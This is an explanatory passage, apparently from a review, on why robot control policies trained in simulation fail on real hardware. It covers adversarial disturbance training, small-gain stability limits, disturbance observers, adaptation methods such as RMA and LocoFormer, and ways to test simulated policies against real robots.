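Pinto and colleagues train a second policy, the adversary, to push the simulated robot in the most harmful way. The two policies pursue opposite goals:

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r\big(s_t,\,a^{\mu}_t,\,a^{\nu}_t\big)\right].$$

The robot's policy $\mu$ chooses actions $a^{\mu}_t$ to increase the total reward, and the adversary $\nu$ chooses forces $a^{\nu}_t$ to reduce it. Training first improves the policy against a fixed adversary, then the adversary against the fixed policy, and repeats. This prepares the policy for something closer to the worst case than to the average.

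The adversary can reproduce effects that it has no setting for. When a simulated one-legged hopper touched the ground, the adversary pushed upward on its foot, which reduced friction. The hopper therefore trained as if on a slippery floor, even though the friction coefficient never changed.

Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots, training 50 policies with an adversary and 50 without one for each task. Policies trained with an adversary at fixed mass and friction handled other masses and friction levels better than those trained without one. They also performed better on average when nothing disturbed them, though for the hopper and a swimming robot, the best policies of each kind performed about equally well. The researchers did not compare them with policies trained on randomized settings or test any on a real robot.

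An engineer still has to decide how strong the adversary may be. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always keep the robot from doing its task. *LiRA* (2024), which trains an adversary for a different kind of robot learning, also requires an engineer to set the maximum disturbance in advance.

Even with a sensible limit, the adversary can improve faster than the robot's policy, which makes its disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses this by measuring harm per unit of disturbance:

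$$\frac{\sum_t c_t}{\sum_t \lVert w_t\rVert^2},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost to the robot at step $t$ and $w_t$ is the disturbance. The adversary tries to increase this ratio and the robot's policy to reduce it. An adversary that doubles its forces must now cause four times as much harm to keep the same score, so brute force no longer pays.

A policy may also learn to resist one particular adversary and remain vulnerable to others. In simulated tests, *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) found that policies trained against a single adversary were fairly robust to random noise in their commands. Policies trained against a group of adversaries held up better when the researchers trained a new adversary to defeat each finished policy.

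Disturbances can also prevent a policy from learning a skill. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports that random pushes kept a two-legged robot from learning to jump or to switch from walking to standing.

### A guarantee against any small error

Training can only include the disturbances that a program happens to generate. Control theory can guarantee that a loop stays stable under every error below a certain size. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, express the error in a simulated joint as a fraction:

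$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{real}}}{P_{\text{sim}}} - 1.$$

Here $P$ describes how a joint responds to a torque that oscillates at a given frequency. If $\Delta = -0.2$, the real joint moves 20% less than the simulated one. Like $P$, $\Delta$ is a complex number that can vary with frequency, so it can also represent delays in the joint's movement.

Take again the joint with inertia $J = 0.1$ kg m², stiffness $k_p = 40$ N·m/rad and damping $k_d = 0.5$ N·m·s/rad, and assume no delay. Let $L$ be the effect of one trip around the simulated control loop. On the real robot it becomes $(1+\Delta)L$. An oscillation can keep itself going only if $1 + (1+\Delta)L = 0$. The left side can be rewritten as

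$$1 + (1+\Delta)L = (1+L)\,(1+\Delta\,T), \qquad T = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The first factor is never zero, because the simulated joint is stable. The second can't be zero if

$$|\Delta|\,|T| < 1$$

at every frequency. This is the small-gain condition. If the error grew gradually from nothing to its full size, the joint would have to pass through a self-sustaining oscillation before it became unstable, and the condition rules that out. (The error itself must also be stable, meaning that the unmodeled effect does not grow on its own.)

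For this joint,

$$|T(\omega)| = \sqrt{\frac{k_p^2 + k_d^2\omega^2}{(k_p - J\omega^2)^2 + k_d^2\omega^2}}.$$

The largest value is 4.15, at 19.7 rad/s, where the joint is close to resonance. Any stable error below $1/4.15 \approx 24\%$ at every frequency therefore leaves the joint stable, whether the error comes from a weak motor, a flexible link or something nobody has thought of.

To tolerate larger errors, an engineer has to make the joint softer or add damping.

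| $k_p$ (N·m/rad) | $k_d$ (N·m·s/rad) | Error that cannot destabilize the joint | Deflection under a 2 N·m load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | Below 24% | 2.9° |
| 10 | 0.5 | Below 44% | 11.5° |
| 40 | 4 | Below 87% | 2.9° |

The softer joint deflects four times as far under the same load. The more heavily damped joint holds its position, but its controller amplifies noise in the measured speed eight times as much.

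The guarantee is also conservative. A real joint with twice the simulated inertia has an error of −50%, beyond the 24% limit, yet this controller would keep it stable. And a robot can fall even if every joint is stable. Applying the condition to a whole walking robot is much harder, because a neural network policy has no simple formula for $T$.

### Measuring a disturbance and canceling it

Yamamori and colleagues change the real motors' low-level control, rather than the simulator, so that each joint moves like its simulated counterpart. A feedforward part calculates the torque needed for the simulated motion, and a feedback part corrects deviations from that motion. They also add a disturbance observer, which estimates the residual torque on the robot and cancels it.

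If a motor model with inertia $J$ and damping $d$ is correct, a torque $\tau$ should produce a predictable acceleration. The observer attributes any difference to a disturbance:

$$\tau_d = \tau - J\ddot\theta - d\,\dot\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the joint's angle. Acceleration calculated from an angle sensor is very noisy, so the observer smooths the estimate with a filter. The controller then adds torque to counteract the estimated disturbance, and repeats the calculation 500 times a second.

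If static friction holds a joint until the torque reaches 2 N·m, and the rest of the controller commands only 0.5 N·m, the joint doesn't move at first. The observer, which needs no friction model, computes that a disturbance is canceling the applied torque and keeps adding more. With the filter setting the researchers used on their robot arm, the torque would reach 2 N·m after about 15 ms.

The filter sets how quickly a disturbance can change before the observer falls behind. For an ideal observer with cutoff frequency $\omega_c$, the fraction of a disturbance left at frequency $\omega$ is

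$$\frac{\omega}{\sqrt{\omega^2 + \omega_c^2}}.$$

On the arm, $\omega_c$ was 200 rad/s, which leaves 10% of a disturbance that oscillates at 20 rad/s uncancelled. On a humanoid with different motors, $\omega_c$ was 10 rad/s, which leaves 89%. The humanoid's observer could therefore cancel a steady load but very little of a sudden footfall.

Yamamori and colleagues first tested a single joint with a 99:1 gearbox. They then trained a policy to move the tip of a seven-joint arm along a figure eight, and measured how far the real motion deviated from the simulated one. Each result is an average over five runs.

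| Low-level control | Deviation of the single joint | Deviation of the arm's tip |
|---|---|---|
| Factory controller | 2.8° | 37 mm |
| Hand-tuned PD controller | 1.9° | 4.7 mm |
| Feedforward and feedback | 0.15° | 2.6 mm |
| The same with a disturbance observer | 0.10° | 1.3 mm |

The full method reduced the arm's deviation by 96.5% compared with the factory controller. A tuned PD controller achieved most of that reduction, but adding the observer to the feedforward and feedback parts halved the remaining deviation. On the single joint, the observer slightly reduced the angle error, but the average speed error rose from 0.013 to 0.032 rad/s.

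The researchers also got a wheeled robot to climb a slope and the humanoid to walk, without further training on either robot. They report no success rates or comparisons for these demonstrations. When training the humanoid, they still randomized properties including floor friction (from 0.3 to 1.6), joint stiffness and the center of mass. Better joint control can't make a real floor match the simulated one, so this method complements randomization.

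The method suits highly geared motors, whose own inertia is greater than that of the parts they move. Many recent legged robots have low gear ratios, so the inertia at a joint changes with the robot's posture. Yamamori and colleagues treat this inertia as constant and list that as a limitation.

### Delays, weak motors and sensor faults

A delay of $T_d$ seconds creates the residual

$$\tau_{\text{res}}(t) = \tau(t - T_d) - \tau(t).$$

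If the torque oscillates at 20 rad/s and the delay is 15 ms, the residual is about 30% as large as the torque, so it rises from 0.3 to 3 N·m when the torque swing rises from 1 to 10 N·m. If the delay makes an oscillation grow, the residual grows with it and eventually exceeds any maximum disturbance chosen for training. This may be another reason random pushes didn't make up for missing latency when Tan and colleagues trained Minitaur.

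The small-gain condition describes a delay better because it measures errors as fractions. Applying the same 24% limit at every frequency would still rule out all delays, since even a tiny one exceeds it at high enough frequencies. Checking the condition separately at each frequency allows delays of up to about 12 ms for the example joint, close to the delay margin calculated earlier.

Random networks can push a joint in the direction it is already moving, so they may imitate a short delay in some episodes. But Cha and colleagues and Handa and colleagues also randomized delays separately, so their results don't show whether random networks could have replaced that randomization.

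Missing torque is a different problem. In the earlier example of the Unitree G1, a knee turning at 20 rad/s could produce 37 N·m, but a simulator with fixed bounds would allow 111 N·m. The residual of −74 N·m is larger in magnitude than the 50 N·m that Cha and colleagues' networks could apply to TOCABI's joints. Even a push of the right size would not be equivalent, because a simulated motor with torque to spare can resist it by producing more torque. A policy may learn to rely on that extra torque, which the real knee cannot produce, so the policy still has to train with the sloping torque limit.

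A disturbance observer doesn't help here either, because it would detect the shortfall and command more current when the motor is already at its limit. Yamamori and colleagues therefore state that their method works only while the motor can follow the simulated motion.

Some failures involve no unexpected force on the robot until it is too late to respond. A motor may follow every command for 19 minutes and then shut down from overheating. Sensor faults also need separate treatment because, as Valassakis and colleagues note, random forces account for errors in the robot's motion but not in its sensor readings. Training with pushes alone does not expose a policy to a frozen camera image or a biased speed estimate.

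## Can a policy adapt on the robot to dynamics it never met in training?

In adaptation, a policy infers from recent movements how the robot it is controlling responds, so it can choose actions that suit that robot rather than actions that work tolerably on all the robots it trained on. Usually the network's weights stay fixed after training in simulation, and only a running summary of recent experience changes. A slower alternative is to record data on the real robot and retrain.

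### How memory lets a policy adapt

A policy with memory carries a list of numbers $m_t$ from each step to the next:

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t,\, m_t),$$

where $o_t$ stands for the sensor readings and $a_t$ for the command. Suppose a robot hand pushes a cube, and the cube moves less than usual. In training, this happened more often with heavy cubes, and pushing harder then earned more reward. Training therefore adjusts $f$ to store the shortfall and $\pi$ to push harder, although nobody tells the network what the cube weighs.

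An ideal memory would hold the probability of every list of simulator settings $\xi$, given the movements so far:

$$p(\xi \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; p(\xi)\,\prod_t T_\xi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $p(\xi)$ is the training distribution, and $T_\xi$ is the probability of the observed movement in a simulator with settings $\xi$. If training never drew certain settings, their $p(\xi)$ is zero, so the product stays zero whatever the robot observes. If the simulator lacks an effect altogether, the calculation can only give the most weight to the simulated robots whose movements come closest to the observed one. A trained network only approximates this rule, so it may do better or worse than the rule on unfamiliar movements.

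Akkaya and colleagues looked for such adaptation in OpenAI's Rubik's Cube policy by running 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube up to 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4 seconds, partly because the cube settled into a better position in the hand. Erasing the policy's memory partway through was a cleaner test of adaptation, because the hand and cube stayed the same. The next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. When the researchers instead drew new physical settings partway through, the flips also slowed and then recovered, but the policy failed more often just after the change, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old settings.

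In the test closest to an unforeseen fault, a joint suddenly seized. The failure rate jumped, then gradually fell. But the policy never did as well as in trials where the joint had been stuck from the start, perhaps because its memory still contained information about the intact hand. Even in those trials, it did worse than with an intact hand. This need not mean that adaptation was incomplete, since a hand with a stuck joint can do less.

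The researchers also trained a small separate network to predict physical settings from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance. Within a few seconds, they were right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50 to 60%, possibly because mass matters less for this task. The memory contains information about the current dynamics, but these tests covered only values inside the training ranges.

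### A rubber glove and tied fingers

On the real hand, the best policy completed half of a standard scramble in six of ten trials and a full scramble in two. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported how far each face had turned. When the policy used cameras for this as well, it completed half a scramble in two of ten trials and never completed a full one.

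These success rates are for an unmodified hand. In separate demonstrations, Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the hand, tied several of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. Although none of this had occurred in training, the policy still performed several flips and face rotations each time. They did not quantify these experiments, so there are no success rates to compare with the 60% and 20%.

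The demonstrations also don't show that the policy adapted. Ordinary feedback might have been enough, since a policy can try again after the cube slips without having adapted. Erasing the policy's memory while the hand wore the glove would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers ran that test only in simulation.

### Rapid motor adaptation

Training with reward alone teaches a network only indirectly what to store in memory. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more direct method, rapid motor adaptation, which trains the network in two phases, both in simulation.

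1. The simulator supplies the policy with information that a real robot would not have. For the four-legged Unitree A1, this was a list $e$ of 17 numbers describing the payload and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the local height of the ground. One network compresses the list into a summary of eight numbers, $z = \mu(e)$, and the policy uses the summary to choose actions. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
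2. A second network, the adaptation module $\phi$, learns to estimate the summary from the last half second of movements and commands. Training reduces the error $\lVert \hat z - z\rVert^2$, where $\hat z$ is the estimate. The simulated robot walks with the module's own imperfect estimates, so the training data include the stumbles they cause.

On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest estimate to act a hundred times a second.

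Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on somewhat wider ranges than it was trained on. Payloads went up to 7 kg, compared with 6 kg in training, and motor strength went up to 122% of normal, compared with 110%. The settings also changed suddenly, about once a second.

| Policy | Simulated success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary randomization, no adaptation | 62.4% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
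| The same policy with its adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| Estimating all 17 numbers instead of the summary | 56.5% |
| Recalculating the summary from 40,000 recorded steps | 41.7% |
| True summary supplied by the simulator | 76.2% |

The fair comparison is with ordinary randomization, because a policy built to receive a summary is at a disadvantage without one. Compared with ordinary randomization, adaptation adds about 11 percentage points and comes close to what perfect information would achieve. Slow adaptation was worse than none, because the settings had changed again by the time the program had recalculated the summary from 40,000 steps.

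The real A1 carried up to 12 kg, which is its own weight and twice the largest payload in training, with a high success rate. With the module switched off, it mostly stayed upright but stopped moving forward above 8 kg. It also crossed a memory-foam mattress in all five trials, although the ground in simulation was always rigid. It crossed an oily sheet in 90% of runs and walked down a flight of trail steps in 70%.

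The payload result is good evidence that adaptation can work beyond the range of values used in training. The mattress result is harder to attribute to the adaptation module, because other policies have crossed soft ground without one. The oily sheet may have been within the training range, since training included friction coefficients down to 0.05. Kumar and colleagues write that training should cover what the robot will encounter.

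The method may also adapt too slowly to prevent a fall. In the simplest model of balance, if a robot's center of mass is 65 cm above the ground and it doesn't step to correct a small lean, the lean can grow about sevenfold in half a second. The policy therefore has to keep the robot upright using feedback alone in the first moments after a change, before the module has much data.

### When the cause has no place in the summary

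An estimator can output only the kinds of estimate it was trained to produce. Suppose a 10 kg wheeled robot has a dragging brake that resists motion with 8 N, and its simulator included different masses but no drag. A 20 N push accelerates the robot at 1.2 m/s², the same as a 16.7 kg robot without drag, so the estimator outputs 16.7 kg. The policy then scales its forces to that mass.

| Intended motion | Result if the policy assumes 10 kg | Result if it assumes 16.7 kg |
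|---|---|---|
| Speed up at 2 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Slow down at 2 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |

The wrong mass estimate helps while the robot speeds up but makes it brake twice as hard as intended, because extra mass resists any change of speed, whereas drag resists speeding up but helps the robot slow down. If the estimator updates during braking, its estimate drops to about 8 kg, which is too low for the next start.

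Kumar and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They argue that the summary doesn't need to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action, and that compression merges settings whose effects look the same. Their results support this, since estimating the 17 numbers separately worked worse. But two causes can look the same during one movement and require different actions in the next, as in the braking example.

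In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that estimators built around a fixed list of physical settings are brittle when several things change at once or when the cause isn't on the list. A heavier payload and higher friction can both appear as resistance to acceleration, and no fixed list fully describes a real robot. Their method instead learns to group short histories of movement without using the values of the physical settings. It outperformed estimators of listed settings in simulated benchmarks, including some with unmodeled changes. The supporting theorem assumes that the new dynamics are close to those in training, so it does not guarantee adaptation to an entirely new effect.

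A wrong estimate can do harm even when the setting is on the list. *Beyond Domain Randomization*, the study whose robot sagged under 15 kg and failed on an oiled sheet, also compared several forms of adaptation in simulation. The robot was a two-legged TRON 1 weighing about 19 kg. The narrow training ranges covered payloads of up to 3 kg and friction coefficients of 0.4 to 1.2. The wide ranges, up to 20 kg and 0.05 to 1.5, covered both test conditions.

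| Policy | Success with 15 kg | Success at a friction coefficient of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Wide ranges with rapid motor adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| Retrained for estimated mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Retrained in a learned model of the robot | 97% | 99% |

With wide ranges alone, the robot walked on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure. Rapid motor adaptation did much better on the same ranges, so it clearly helped inside the training range, but its success with the payload varied greatly among the three training runs.

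In the low-friction test, retraining for estimated settings made performance worse. The program replayed recorded movements in the training simulator and searched for the mass and friction that best reproduced them. It estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89, but the true value was 0.25. A policy trained for that much friction failed every time, while the unadapted narrow-range policy succeeded in about half of its attempts. The paper does not explain the bad estimate. The test took place in a different simulator with its own contact calculations, so the friction estimate may have compensated for other differences between the simulators.

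### General adaptation or interpolation?

The estimators that failed above learned from a fairly short list of settings. If training were varied enough, a policy might instead learn a general way to find out how any body moves. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) argue for this view in *LocoFormer*. They trained a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and gave it a much longer memory than usual, which reached back up to about 18 seconds and carried over after falls.

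The researchers tested the policy on simulations of ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on. The score is the average distance covered toward a goal, where 1 means reaching it.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Same training, with a simpler recurrent memory | 0.37 |
| Short memory, but given each robot's true dimensions | 0.78 |
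| Separate policy trained for each robot | 0.99 |

Varied training was therefore not enough by itself, because the simpler memory failed to use it. In another simulated test, Liu and colleagues doubled the randomization ranges. The robots stayed up longer with more practice, so the policy was still adapting outside its training ranges.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on a real Go2, a four-legged robot, after locking one of its knees. The robot tipped forward at first, then shifted its weight and walked within two or three seconds. After they removed its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. A robot using only its hind legs fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. The researchers give no success rates for these demonstrations.

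Whether these results count as general adaptation depends on how new the changes were to the policy. Liu and colleagues note that their program never generated three-legged robots. But it did vary joint limits widely, and a locked knee is a joint with almost no range. Robots with different leg lengths were also common in training. A skeptic can therefore describe the policy as interpolating within an enormous collection of bodies, or extending slightly beyond it. On that view, more variety in training lets the policy handle more bodies, but each new body must still resemble something it trained on.

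The evidence so far supports adaptation to larger changes of a familiar kind much better than adaptation to any kind of change. Measured tests that doubled the ranges used in training, or used a 12 kg payload after training with 6 kg, made familiar settings more extreme but didn't introduce new problems such as a heating motor or a frozen sensor. The demonstrations with tied fingers and shortened legs come closer to new kinds of change, but nobody measured how often the policies succeeded.

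Adaptation is much easier when engineers know what may change. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator to detect restricted joints and changes in body mass within 0.4 seconds. A real Go2 kept walking with a fully locked leg and with a 5 kg payload, while policies without adaptation failed. Training had included severely restricted joints and extra masses of up to 7 kg. The result is useful for robots whose joints may fail, but it tests only whether the robot can recognize the kinds of changes included in training.

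Because of its breadth, LocoFormer needed about 500 times as much computing as a policy for one robot. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that people had to design the collection of robot bodies by hand.

### Learning from the real robot

Data from the robot itself contain the effects of delays, loose joints and weak motors whether or not anyone has thought of them. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, used such data to correct a simulator. They first trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to imitate human movements, then ran the policies on the real robot and recorded its motion with external cameras and onboard sensors. Replaying the recorded commands in the simulator produced different movements. A correction network $\pi^\Delta$ learned to alter each command so that the simulated robot would end up where the real one had:

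$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

For example, if the simulated motors are too strong, the network learns to weaken the leg commands so that the simulated robot fails to jump, like the real one. The researchers froze this correction, trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, and then ran the policy on the real robot without the correction.

Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips. The energetic movements overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection. The correction therefore covered only the four ankle joints, which needed 100 clips. The average position error of the robot's body parts fell from 61 to 50 mm on a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm on a celebration move that was not in the recordings. These are clear improvements, but they come from only two movements.

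Gao and colleagues chose the ankles because they already knew that the G1's ankle linkages were hard to simulate and guessed that the main error was there. The correction depends only on the robot's present state and command. If the recorded state doesn't include motor temperature, the network can't distinguish a hot motor from a cool one in the same position.

Learned corrections can make a policy worse. In one of the study's simulated comparisons, a network that corrected the predicted motion instead of the commands lowered success on difficult movements from 100% to 67%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, with small prediction errors growing over time.

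Yamamori and colleagues tried ASAP on their seven-joint arm as a comparison for their own method. ASAP's correction reduced the difference between simulation and reality, but its large commands destabilized further training. The resulting policy was not substantially better on the real arm than one using the factory controller. Yamamori's version of ASAP learned to match the robot over a single step of 1/60 of a second, whereas Gao and colleagues got their best policies by matching a full second. The result may therefore be due more to the short matching period than to a general weakness of ASAP.

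*Beyond Domain Randomization* replaced the simulator with a neural network for the final stage of training. The network first learned to predict the simulated robot's motion, then trained on about 30 minutes of real data for each condition. The researchers then improved the walking policy inside this learned model. The real TRON 1 succeeded in four of five trials with the 15 kg payload and all five on the oiled sheet, up from zero in both conditions.

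The learned model can be dangerously wrong. When trained on data from only one policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that immediately collapsed in the simulator used as a check. Collecting the same amount of data from 320 policies instead of one raised the retrained policy's score from 0.15 to 0.90 (higher is better). For this reason, the researchers used 20 different policies to collect the real data.

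Collecting varied data requires the robot to move in varied ways, which makes a fall more likely when it already has trouble standing. The researchers chose policies they considered controllable, and they name safer data collection as future work. Kumar and colleagues had designed rapid motor adaptation partly to avoid this risk, arguing that even three to five minutes of walking data may be impractical to collect if the robot keeps falling. The 30 minutes of data also cover only one condition, so a robot that later picks up a different load or wears out a joint may need new data and more training.

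## Can tests reveal a missing effect before deployment, or monitoring catch it during operation?

An engineer who watches a robot fall can rarely see why it fell. Finding the cause takes four steps:

1. Measure the suspected effect on the robot, without the policy running.
2. Add the effect to the simulator at its measured size.
3. Run the failed policy, unchanged, in the new simulator and check that it fails in the same way.
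4. Retrain with the effect included and check that the failure disappears on the robot.

The third step is easy to skip. If the old policy still succeeds in the new simulator, the effect is probably too weak to explain the failure by itself, and a retrained policy that works may be succeeding for another reason. Tan and colleagues took the first, second and fourth steps when they studied Minitaur's latency. Kang and colleagues took the third step with their flipping robot. Its old policy failed in simulation under a realistic torque limit, but they never ran that policy on hardware.

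### Measurements that separate one effect from another

The motor-pulse test on Minitaur suits the first step because it requires neither a policy nor a motor model. It times the whole loop from command to reported movement, so it doesn't show whether the computer, the data link or the motor causes the delay. Engineers also need to repeat the test because Minitaur's main computer ran its control loop at a variable 150 to 200 Hz, so the timing of a single pulse could be off by one loop interval, or 5 to 7 ms. A small twitch may also have a different delay from a full stride, since the response time of some actuators depends on the size of the movement.

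Replaying recorded commands tests for more effects at once. An engineer records the commands from a run on the robot, sends them to the simulated robot from the same starting position, and compares how the two robots' joints move. How each effect works suggests which differences to look for.

| How the real joint differs from the simulated one | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Same movement, later by a constant time | Delay |
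| Falls short only in fast, forceful movements | Torque-speed limit or low battery voltage |
| Pauses whenever the force reverses | Backlash |
| Stays still until the command is large enough | Static friction |

Replay works well for an arm, or for a legged robot hanging from a frame. A walking robot is unstable, so a tiny difference at the start can make the simulated robot fall within a second or two, even in a good simulator. Engineers can avoid this by replaying short segments, each starting from a recorded position.

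If the simulated joints move like the real ones, the cause of the failure is probably elsewhere. *Physical AI* recommends comparing real and simulated sensor readings in matching situations, sorting failures by object and starting position, and checking whether attempts that succeed in the simulator would fail in reality. In its invented example, robots grasp office drawers correctly but can't pull them open. The drawer opens easily in a simulated copy of the scene, which suggests the problem is the drawer rather than the robot's vision or grip. Pulling the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper then reveals a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks.

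### Why engineers often blame the wrong cause

Different causes can produce the same result in a test. The joint described earlier has stiffness $k_p = 40$ N·m/rad and damping $k_d = 0.5$ N·m·s/rad. A delay of $T = 5$ ms removes about $k_p T = 0.2$ N·m·s/rad of the damping, so the joint keeps swinging for about as long as one with no delay and a damping of 0.3 N·m·s/rad. An engineer who sees only how long the joint swings can't tell whether the cause is a delay or low damping.

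Raising the stiffness to 120 shows whether delay or low damping is the cause. The same delay now removes 0.6 from the damping, more than the joint has, so the swings grow, whereas with low damping alone they still die out. *Physical AI* notes that motor strength, payload and controller gain can also combine in different ways to produce nearly the same motion. It recommends fast reversals to test the motors, controlled pushes to test friction and loaded lifts to test inertia.

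Retraining with a suspected missing effect added to the simulator may fix a failure without proving that the effect caused it. The new policy may do better because it moves more gently, or by chance. Tan and colleagues saw large differences in real performance among their controllers, so comparing one policy from before the change with one from after it is weak evidence. A fairer comparison would include a second new policy, trained for the same length of time without the suspected effect.

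The cause can also be something nobody thought to check. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested policies for a cheap 3D-printed arm in simulation and on hardware. One policy put a single object into a bin in nine of nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. Hickok mainly blames the real plastic bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place, although the failures could look like a vision or grasping problem. Rerunning the simulation with a lighter bin would test that explanation.

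### Stress tests and second simulators

Before using hardware, engineers can test a policy in simulation under conditions outside its training ranges. Changing one setting at a time, as Xie and colleagues did with payload and latency, shows how much change in each setting the policy tolerates. Engineers can then compare each limit with a measurement from the robot.

Tests that change one setting at a time miss harmful combinations. The example joint is stable with either a 10 ms delay or twice the stiffness, but not with both, because doubling the stiffness cuts the delay it can tolerate from about 12 ms to 6 ms. With 20 settings, testing a high and a low value of each one separately takes 40 runs. Testing those values for every pair of settings takes 760, and testing every combination of low, normal and high values takes about 3.5 billion. A practical compromise is to test all the pairs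 and then many randomly chosen larger combinations.

A sim-to-sim test runs the finished policy in a simulator other than the one it was trained in. Chen and colleagues run their humanoid policies in MuJoCo, then in Webots with the same robot model and software interface as on the real robot. They use any failures to revise the randomization ranges and other training settings. *UniLab* (2026) moved policies in both directions between two simulators. Because the policy stays the same, any change in its performance comes from the simulator. After the switch, the average error in joint position stayed within 3 mm of its original value for a dance and within 19 mm for a flip off a wall.

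Testing a policy in a second simulator can reveal that it depends on the first one's contact solver, time step or simplified geometry. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), for example, only the second simulator, MuJoCo, models the robot's closed linkages in full, and the researchers checked it against hardware. A policy that exploits the first simulator's simpler leg model could therefore fail in MuJoCo before it reaches the robot.

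However, simulators share many omissions. Aljalbout and colleagues write that most treat a robot's links as rigid, and that simulators rarely model the battery and typically leave out wear. Two simulators may also load the same file describing the robot, in which case their agreement is no evidence that the masses and motor models in it are right. The acrobatic humanoid in *OmniXtreme* tripped its power protection on landings that had worked in two simulators.

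### How well simulated results predict real ones

Researchers often measure how well a simulation agrees with the real robot by ranking several policies on each. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Studies vary widely in how closely simulated rankings of policies match real ones. Hickok ran five policies, none trained on real data from the test setup, on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real arm. Both tests ranked the policies in the same order (a rank correlation of 1), but simulation overstated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the 225 pairs of attempts, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the robot. *H2RBench* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.85 for policies trained in two different ways. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found correlations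 of only 0.18 to 0.58 for nine models. Real performance dropped most on tasks that required precise alignment or complex contact.

Simulation can also underestimate real performance. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes in every real attempt but in only 34% of simulated ones. An engineer therefore can't assume that a simulated success rate is an upper limit on the real one.

These studies concern robot arms, and many of the policies differed greatly in skill, which makes them easier to rank. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) set a harder test with 13 walking policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid, taken from two training runs after the rewards had stopped improving much. Each policy stepped in place in MuJoCo and on the real robot. The rank correlation between simulated and real performance stayed below 0.25, and the training rewards were an even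 worse guide, correlating negatively with real performance.

Khor and Weng also had the robot walk over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, and imitated these in simulation by applying forces of up to 20 N to the ankles and feet. For five policies, the rank correlation was 1 when the score included posture and joint movement, but −0.3 when it included only torso stability. Five policies are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but the contrast shows that a simulator may predict one aspect of performance and not another.

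The researchers' remedy is to rank policies by a pessimistic score. If $q(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurred in simulation and $r(s)$ is its reward, they calculate

$$\min_{\rho}\;\sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s \frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)} - 1 \le k,$$

where $\rho$ is another set of state frequencies and $k$ limits how far it may differ from $q$. At the best value of $k$, this raised the rank correlation for the 13 policies to 0.55, but finding that value required the real results. The method also can't include states that never occurred in simulation, because the fraction becomes infinite when $q(s) = 0$. If a missing effect puts the robot in a completely new situation, the pessimistic score leaves that situation out.

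A few real trials can correct many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) introduced a method for this called SureSim, which runs some tests in both places. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{real}_i - \text{sim}_i\right).$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of $N = 1{,}000$ simulated attempts. In $n = 20$ matched tests, it succeeds 16 times in simulation and 12 times on the robot, a drop of 20 percentage points. The corrected estimate of its success rate on the robot is therefore $80 - 20 = 60\%$. The correction includes the average harm from missing effects in those tests, even if nobody has identified them. According to *Physical AI*, the method needs 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials for the same precision. *When the World Is the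 Test Suite* (2026) adds that the simulated runs don't improve precision when their outcomes correlate poorly with the real ones.

### What ten successes prove

If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

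| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
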